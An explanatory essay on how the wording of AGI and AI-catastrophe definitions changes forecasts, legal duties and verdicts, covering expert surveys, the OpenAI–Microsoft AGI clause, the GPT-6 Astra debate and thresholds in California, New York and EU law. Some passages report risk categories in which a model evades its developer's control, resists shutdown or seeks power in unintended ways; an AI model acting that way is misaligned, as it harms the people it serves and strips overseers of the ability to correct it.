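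Economists' forecasts suggest that AI's abilities can grow rapidly without an equally large effect on the economy. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports results that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. About 62.6% of American adults were in the labour force in 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55%, even if AI progresses rapidly.

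One can also grade consequences on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The grades make it easier to see how large a change someone predicts, but the panel still had to judge what makes one technology as important as another.

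### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best evidence of how much the wording of these definitions matters comes from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be more likely than others to answer. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

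The survey had two questions about machines that outdo people at everything, assigned to respondents at random. One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when it would be possible to build machines that do any job better than people and at lower cost. Both questions included instructions to ignore things where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

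Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

This is odd, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every task in every occupation. The probability for occupations should therefore be at least as high as for tasks at every date. Instead, at the date when the average for tasks reached 50%, the average for occupations was still below 20%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version, report gaps of more than sixty years between the two forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But they were assigned to the questions at random, and chance is very unlikely to have produced such a gap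 three times.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) analysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the averaging didn't create it either. Among people asked when there would be an even chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for the probability by a fixed date, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

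Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention several possibilities:

- **The run-up to the question.** Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.
- **An extra assumption.** Only the question about tasks told people to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a ban would give a later date for occupations.
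- **Physical work.** "Task" may suggest something done at a desk, while "occupation" brings plumbing and nursing to mind.
- **Adoption.** Respondents may have answered when employers would actually replace their staff, despite the instruction.

It is also possible that people think an occupation is more than a list of tasks. A head teacher has to notice which of forty small problems matters today and answer for the result, and neither seems like a separate task. If people think this way, the two definitions differ, and the forecasts may be consistent.

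The misreading about adoption is at least easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question asked. Adamczewski's analysis also fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' probabilities of full automation fall into two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Two readings of the question could produce that pattern, but so could real disagreement about AI. Researchers could learn more by asking the occupation question without the run-up, or by asking separately about desk work, physical work and adoption.

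Some of the variation comes from how the question was asked rather than from the definition. Under the same definition, based on tasks, people who had to name years reached an even chance after 17 years, while people who had to give probabilities for fixed dates reached it after 34. The difference of 69 years is still much larger than that, and it seems to matter for policy. A government that expects full automation in 2047 has to think about people who are now at school, but it could leave the problem to later generations if it expected automation in 2116.

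Adamczewski recommends treating the two questions as versions of one and pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if the gap between the answers is only due to wording. But if respondents had two concepts in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither, much like an average of Carnap's two kinds of probability. Publishing separate dates for tasks and occupations would be safer, although readers tend to pass on only one. Of seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either date, six gave only the task date and none gave only the occupation date.

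### Other wordings, other dates

Surveys with different definitions have produced a wide range of dates.

| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2136 |
| 2018 | 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do | about 2043 |
| 2018 | 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do | about 2068 |
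| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2116 |
| 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, within a cost limit | 2050, if a panel agrees before 2100 that it has happened |

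The earliest of these surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The rows differ in wording, but also in who answered and when, so we can't attribute all the variation to the definitions.

The two figures for 2018 are easier to compare, because they come from the same survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that raising the requirement from 90% to 99% of paid tasks doubled the expected wait from 25 years to 50. Their respondents thought machines could already automate 21.5% of paid tasks, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. On these figures, machines would be able to do "most" paid tasks between 2023 and 2028. The Charter definition is stricter, because it requires machines to outperform people at tasks, not just automate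 them. Still, someone who reads "most" as just over half should expect AGI decades before someone who reads it as nearly all.

The 2026 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition specifies almost everything the Charter leaves open. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote in the same article summarises the requirement as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which sets a higher human standard and omits the cost limit.

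The 2050 date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The same arithmetic gives about a 20% chance by 2039, yet the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other from averages, but it suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform society before it meets this definition of AGI.

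Grace ran her survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In the 2023 survey, respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, came less than three years later. The survey's dates may therefore be much too late, but this doesn't explain why those for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart.

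### A contract that depended on AGI

Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once there was AGI, so the meaning of AGI became a commercial question. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived early, and Microsoft if it arrived late. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

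OpenAI's public definition at that time, the one in its Charter, is simple and close to ordinary usage, but a contract needs a definition that two parties with opposite interests can apply and get the same answer. The Charter wording fails badly at this, because OpenAI could have counted the desk tasks a system was able to do while Microsoft counted all the jobs people were still doing, without either misreading it.

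In December 2024 The Information reported a very different definition, which Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This gave the parties a number in a unit that accountants already use, so nobody would have to decide which humans to compare with a system or whether housework is valuable. But the definition was less exact than the figure suggests, because the reported wording concerns profits that systems are *able* to generate, and an audit covers only profits that a company has made. Suppose a system earns $10 billion in profit a year and its abilities never change. If the rule counts profits earned, the system becomes AGI at the end of its tenth year. If the rule counts the ability to earn them, the system may have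 been AGI from the start, but nobody could have known this without predicting ten years of prices and competition.

It also discarded nearly everything that people mean by AGI, including breadth, autonomy, learning and any comparison with humans. A program that only chose advertisements could qualify if it was profitable enough. If two companies had equally brilliant systems and competed until prices barely covered costs, neither system might ever qualify. The definition's similarity to the ordinary concept is therefore very low, and it gets clear cases wrong both by including systems that aren't AGI and by excluding systems that are.

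The figure was the total that the early investors could receive, so Microsoft would not lose its rights before OpenAI's technology could repay them. It is quite reasonable as a definition of "the investors can now be paid in full", but someone who knew only that the contract ended at "AGI" would not have known that the word meant this.

The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. This goes some way towards the independent evaluators that Aguilera Briones asks for, and experts can weigh breadth and autonomy, which a profit figure doesn't measure. But the announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged, without saying what it was, so an outsider could not tell whether the panel would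 judge a machine's abilities or its earning power. As OpenAI described the process, the panel would also have nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

The same agreement made the panel's verdict less important. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share payments still depended on the panel. For models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before any declaration of AGI, the companies set limits on computing power, which engineers can measure during training.

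On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to be the end of the clause.

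A date and a cap are exact and simple contract terms. They have no similarity to AGI, but they don't need any, because the companies had stopped using the concept to decide who pays whom. For that purpose the change was surely an improvement, though it gave up the 2019 arrangement's promise that AGI itself would stay outside Microsoft's licence. When Brockman said five months later that AGI had perhaps arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

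## Do rival definitions of AGI agree about the same system?

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The technology writer M. G. Siegler recounts that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

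Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he didn't explain what he meant by AGI. He had already made a similar announcement that year, when, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

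The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, though The Next Web attributes one of OpenAI's public definitions, "generally smarter than humans", to Brockman. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She didn't believe Astra was AGI, because she saw no definition stable enough to judge it by.

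Without a definition, Huang's sentence rules out very little. It had been true since the chatbots of 2023 if "AGI" means the lowest general level of Google DeepMind's grid, but it was plainly false if the term means an era without wage labour. Brockman was more informative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A pollster could check that claim by asking people, without deciding what AGI is.

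Some replies were about the evidence and others about the meaning of "AGI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On the same day as Huang's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, which could be true whether or not Astra is AGI.

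The consultancy Forrester concludes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI already exists. It applies criteria it had published in August 2025, and setting criteria before seeing the system is good practice. These define AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. However, the verdict depends on the lowest of four stages, "competent AGI", which requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. Software that needs close supervision in one domain is hardly acting autonomously across several, so a system could reach this stage without meeting Forrester's own definition.

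### Astra against the tests

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, and found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (extremely hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society treats such results as evidence about several parts of general intelligence, but notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some others.

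Several of the better-known tests can be sorted by the evidence available that month.

| Test | What the system must do | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | Work out and win unfamiliar games | Met: 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | The same, carrying forward only its own visible notes | Not met: 62.7% |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | Not shown: Marcus knew of no AI that had completed even one |
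| Imitation Game | Pass for a person in conversation | Not judged directly: the evidence concerns earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Not judged directly: the evidence concerns earlier GPT models |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do ordinary human jobs acceptably | Not judged: OpenAI gave no share of jobs |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not judged: Astra would need a robot body |

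The two ARC-AGI-3 results matter most here because the organisation that runs the test has its own definition of AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and ARC Prize's human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among only those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than this baseline.

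ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", for two reasons. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard set-up, where Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Its other reason is that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Solving ARC-AGI-3 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to count as AGI.

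The ten tasks from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage come closer to setting a threshold, since the two proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Launch notes copied into the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* include Marcus's remark that he knew of no successes. He made it before anyone had tried Astra on the tasks, so it doesn't show that Astra would fail. Forrester also objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

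The launch included surprisingly little evidence on whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own Charter, which concerns economically valuable work. The company left out one of its own benchmarks of such work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. A score on that benchmark wouldn't have shown that Astra outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work, but it would have been more relevant than evidence from mathematics.

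### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones had asked a different question in June 2026: how well could each definition settle a public verdict at all? The framework has five criteria, each scored low, partial or high:

- Testability: could competent evaluators run a test and agree on the result?
- Breadth: does the definition require success across very different domains, fixed in advance, or on tasks the system was not prepared for?
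- Autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals? A clear "no" scores as well as a clear "yes".
- Comparison: does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- Stability: can evaluators still compare old results with new ones after a revision?

Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement, and scored one example from each. A sixth position, which rejects any threshold, was scored only for testability. A separate audit records who wrote each definition and who stands to gain from it.

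| What counts | Example | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a grid of levels | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A full profile of human abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
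| Efficiency of learning | Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No threshold | *Unsocial Intelligence* | Low | – | – | – | – |

No family of definitions scores highest on every criterion, and none scores high on stability. Chollet's family loses points on stability because ARC-AGI's makers rebuilt the test to be harder, so scores on the first version aren't directly comparable with scores on the second.

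The rows for human abilities and efficient learning have identical scores, yet the two definitions could easily disagree about whether a system is AGI. A system that learns new games faster than people do but can't remember last week could meet the efficient-learning definition and fail the human-abilities one. The scores indicate whether a definition is fit for classifying systems, so they can't settle which of two equally fit definitions to use.

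Aguilera Briones then applied the families of definitions to the argument, common between 2023 and 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The conclusion can follow under a definition based on task performance, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. An economic definition can't settle the question without evidence that the systems can replace workers widely. The systems count only as "Emerging AGI" on the grid of levels. They are not AGI when judged by a full profile of abilities, because they had serious gaps in long-term memory. They also don't qualify under a definition based on efficient learning, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Anyone who rejects thresholds declines to say whether the systems are AGI.

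Beating a well-educated adult at many tasks is much easier than matching that adult at everything, but the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests a demanding standard, which is partly why the argument sounds strong. A defender could reply that a system that already does most of what educated adults do for a living shouldn't need a human-like memory to qualify. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as a reason to choose a more permissive definition and argue for it openly.

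One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and nobody has yet tested whether independent evaluators would agree. Some of the marks are open to challenge. *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for testability, although it acknowledges that different graders may reach different totals. Chollet's family gets the same mark because of ARC-AGI, but his 2019 formula would surely do worse, since it contains quantities that no program can compute. Nobody proposed the composite in the top row, so its poor marks are weak evidence of how a careful defender's version would score. Most of the marks would rise if the defender fixed the list of tasks and named a percentile of a particular population.

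The evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is badly out of date. By the second half of 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, four times the score used to conclude "no" under the efficient-learning definition. The scores in the table are much less dated than the verdicts because they depend on how the definitions are worded, not on what the latest model can do.

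### A forecasting question with fixed rules

Forecasters have to define "AGI" so that someone can later judge whether they were right. Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", with criteria fixed in advance for what such a system must do, and a separate question on "general" AI. In the second half of 2026, both questions were still open. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, so the choice of definition changed the median forecast by more than three years.

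The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved both later and earlier. The forecast was 18 October 2025 when someone opened a market on the question, according to Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but that day passed without a resolution. A later Metaculus listing gave a median of 23 June 2028, which then came forward to 2027. Forecasters may have changed their minds about AI or about when a system would satisfy these particular rules, and the medians alone don't show which. The words "tested" and "publicly announced" could also delay a resolution, since a system might have the required abilities for months before anyone runs the tests.

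In the comments on the market, one trader bet against an early date because the Metaculus rules included the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a single unified system. Another wouldn't trade because the market's own rule also required agreement among "industry experts", whom this trader considered biased. A fixed list of tests makes a question easier to resolve, but one odd requirement can delay the answer. Experts can use common sense, but they may disagree about what AGI means, which is the problem the rules were meant to avoid.

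Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would *claim* that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. Answering this didn't require a definition of AGI, and the answer was no.

### What more testing could settle

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may disagree about what it can do, which of several properties "AGI" refers to, or how much of that property a system needs to count as AGI.

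More tests can settle disagreements about what Astra can do, such as Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old or how many of Marcus and Brundage's tasks Astra would complete. Tests have already settled some questions of this kind. For example, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after the systems learned to finish the games, and Astra's results proved this wrong.

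Tests can't settle how reliable a system must be to count as AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Astra can work unaided for 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only for 70 minutes at 80%. If a definition of AGI requires a system to do a full day's work on its own, Astra meets it at 50% reliability but not at 80%. Which threshold to choose depends on what the system will be used for. Fifty per cent might be enough for a researcher who can easily check every result, but not for a company that wants to hand over its payroll.

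Forrester and Huxiu both report that what Astra learns in a game does not carry over once the run ends, but they reach opposite verdicts. Forrester concludes that Astra has just passed the threshold for learning, while Huxiu cites this limitation as one reason for saying that Astra is far from general.

Tests also cannot settle what the word means. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that as long as a system learns and adapts as one would expect, whether it stores its memories inside the model or in notes to itself is a detail. Johnson asked why economic value should define general intelligence. All three could accept every result in the table of tests without changing their positions.

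Huxiu argues that the continuing dispute is evidence that AGI has not been reached, since people would stop arguing if a system had crossed the threshold. That would be a good argument if everyone had the same threshold in mind. Astronomers who agreed about Pluto's mass and orbit still disagreed about whether it was a planet. A system that met every definition would end the argument, but people could argue indefinitely about one that met only some, however well they understood it.

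One can locate a disagreement by asking both people to bet on the results of tests that nobody has run yet. If they would place the same bets, they agree about the system. Each can then name a measurement and the score that would count as AGI. If they name the same measurement but different scores, they disagree about the threshold. If they name different measurements, they probably mean different things by the word. Walsh, for example, means all human cognitive abilities, while Forrester means three abilities at a modest level. If someone finds a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, Astra won't meet Walsh's definition, but Forrester will have no reason to change its verdict.

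## How many deaths or dollars make a catastrophe?

People who argue about AGI often can't agree on what to measure. For a catastrophe, deaths and money are obvious measures, and both legislators and forecasters have set thresholds for them. But the number of people required can differ by a factor of about sixteen million. Under a California law, an AI incident is large enough to count as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures 51 people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

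### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model (one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

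- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful federal government activity, harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, and losses in share value.

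A paraphrase can easily change this definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, whereas the statute requires both the conduct and the harm. Under the summary's version, the risk that a model will escape its developer's control is catastrophic even if it could hurt nobody. The summary also puts the threshold at "50 or more people" instead of the statute's "more than 50", so an incident with exactly 50 victims would meet only the summary's threshold.

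New York has adopted almost the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same two thresholds, list of conduct and reference to a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test was much harder to meet, since a 2% chance of disaster is foreseeable, and arguably material, but not probable.

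The numbers are the only exact part of the definition. Neither law defines "serious injury" or "incident", or specifies how likely a harm must be before the risk of it is material. Developers choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The 50-person figure is easiest to apply after something has gone wrong, when a developer has to decide whether to report it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

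Even then there are borderline cases. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent that kills 30 people and could easily have killed 300, it is unclear whether the catastrophic risk has materialised or only a smaller harm. If the deaths had instead resulted from the developer losing control of the model, the developer would have to report them, because a separate clause covers any death or bodily injury from loss of control. The two states set a much lower threshold for reporting loss-of-control accidents than for planning for them.

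From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result, which are sensible tests for any legal definition. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". At 3% annual inflation, that definition's $1 billion threshold would lose half its real value in about 23 years.

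### A risk without a number

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a figure for deaths or damage. Under *Article 3*, the risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the AI models' wide reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

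Under the EU AI Act, a "systemic risk" must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as AI improves, so a model might meet it this year and fall below it next year without becoming any less dangerous.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the duty more definite. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, from working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, names four risks that a company following the code must always assess:

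- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and from the concentration of power. The code mentions that a systemic risk may be fast-moving or hard to reverse, but it requires neither.

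The Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for harm that has already happened. A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to property, the environment or a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

### Ten per cent of humanity

Researchers who study the worst disasters use much higher thresholds. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They counted a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, and they deliberately left the cases in between vague. Judged by deaths alone, COVID-19 is in the vague range if one uses the roughly seven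 million deaths that governments reported, but above the upper threshold if one uses the World Health Organization's estimate of almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted events without a vague range for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. As Rose Hadshar reports in an account written with the institute, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The median forecasts for AI were:

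| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' figure for catastrophe is four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is more than five times theirs. Who answered matters at least as much as which event they were asked about. The experts' figure for *extinction* is higher than the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, so a headline that gives "the risk from AI" as 2% or 3% could refer to either of these.

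The participants stopped updating these forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked 38 resolved questions. Language models had done much better than expected on three benchmarks. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. This is a reason to distrust both groups about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that either was wrong about how likely a capable system is to kill people.

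The way a question is asked may affect risk estimates more than the definition does. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) cited a separate survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but thought it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants.

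Other forecasts have used different events. Hadshar lists three:

- **A billion deaths.** A survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100. It gave the same figure for extinction, as if an AI disaster of that size would be very unlikely to stop short of killing everyone.
- **A trillion dollars.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance at about 14% by 2070 that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, "say, collectively" more than $1 trillion.
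- **A smaller population.** Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the human population by more than 10% by 2100.

The Metaculus event is defined by a fall in population, so births can offset deaths, while the tournament's definition counts only deaths. The world's population normally grows by about 4% in five years. If AI killed 10.5% of people over five years while births continued as usual, the population would fall by only about 7%. That would be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition but would not meet Metaculus's threshold of a 10% fall.

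A much lower threshold can make a catastrophe far more probable. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill about a million people within ten years. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### Three cases

The definitions differ in what they count as well as in how much of it they require.

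| Definition | What it counts | Threshold | Time window | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | People killed or seriously injured; property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | A single incident | A frontier model contributes materially through listed conduct |
| EU: systemic risk | Effects on the market, health, safety, rights and society | "Significant impact" | None | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |
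| EU: serious incident | Deaths and several other harms | One death, or another serious harm | An incident | An AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | Deaths; economic loss | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | None | None required |
| Carlsmith: high-impact harm | Damage from all incidents together | About $1 trillion | By 2070 | AI systems seek power in unintended ways |
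| Tournament: catastrophe | Deaths | More than 10% of humans | Five years | AI causes the deaths |
| Tournament: extinction | Survivors | Fewer than 5,000 | By the forecast date | AI causes the fall |

Three imaginary cases help show what each definition leaves out. In the first, a model breaks into payment systems and causes $2 billion of damage, but nobody dies. In the second, 400 hospitals each lose control of their own copy of a model, at different times over two years, and ten people die at each hospital. In the third, governments everywhere hand their decisions to AI systems over thirty years, until elections no longer change anything. Nobody dies, and most people become richer.

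| Definition | $2 billion cyberattack | 4,000 deaths in 400 incidents | Slow loss of self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Yes, if the model acted without oversight or escaped control | No, unless the incidents count as one | No |
| EU: systemic risk | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| EU: serious incident | Yes | Yes, each of them | Only where it breaches rights law |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | The bounds don't decide |
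| Carlsmith | No | No | No |
| Tournament: catastrophe | No | No | No |
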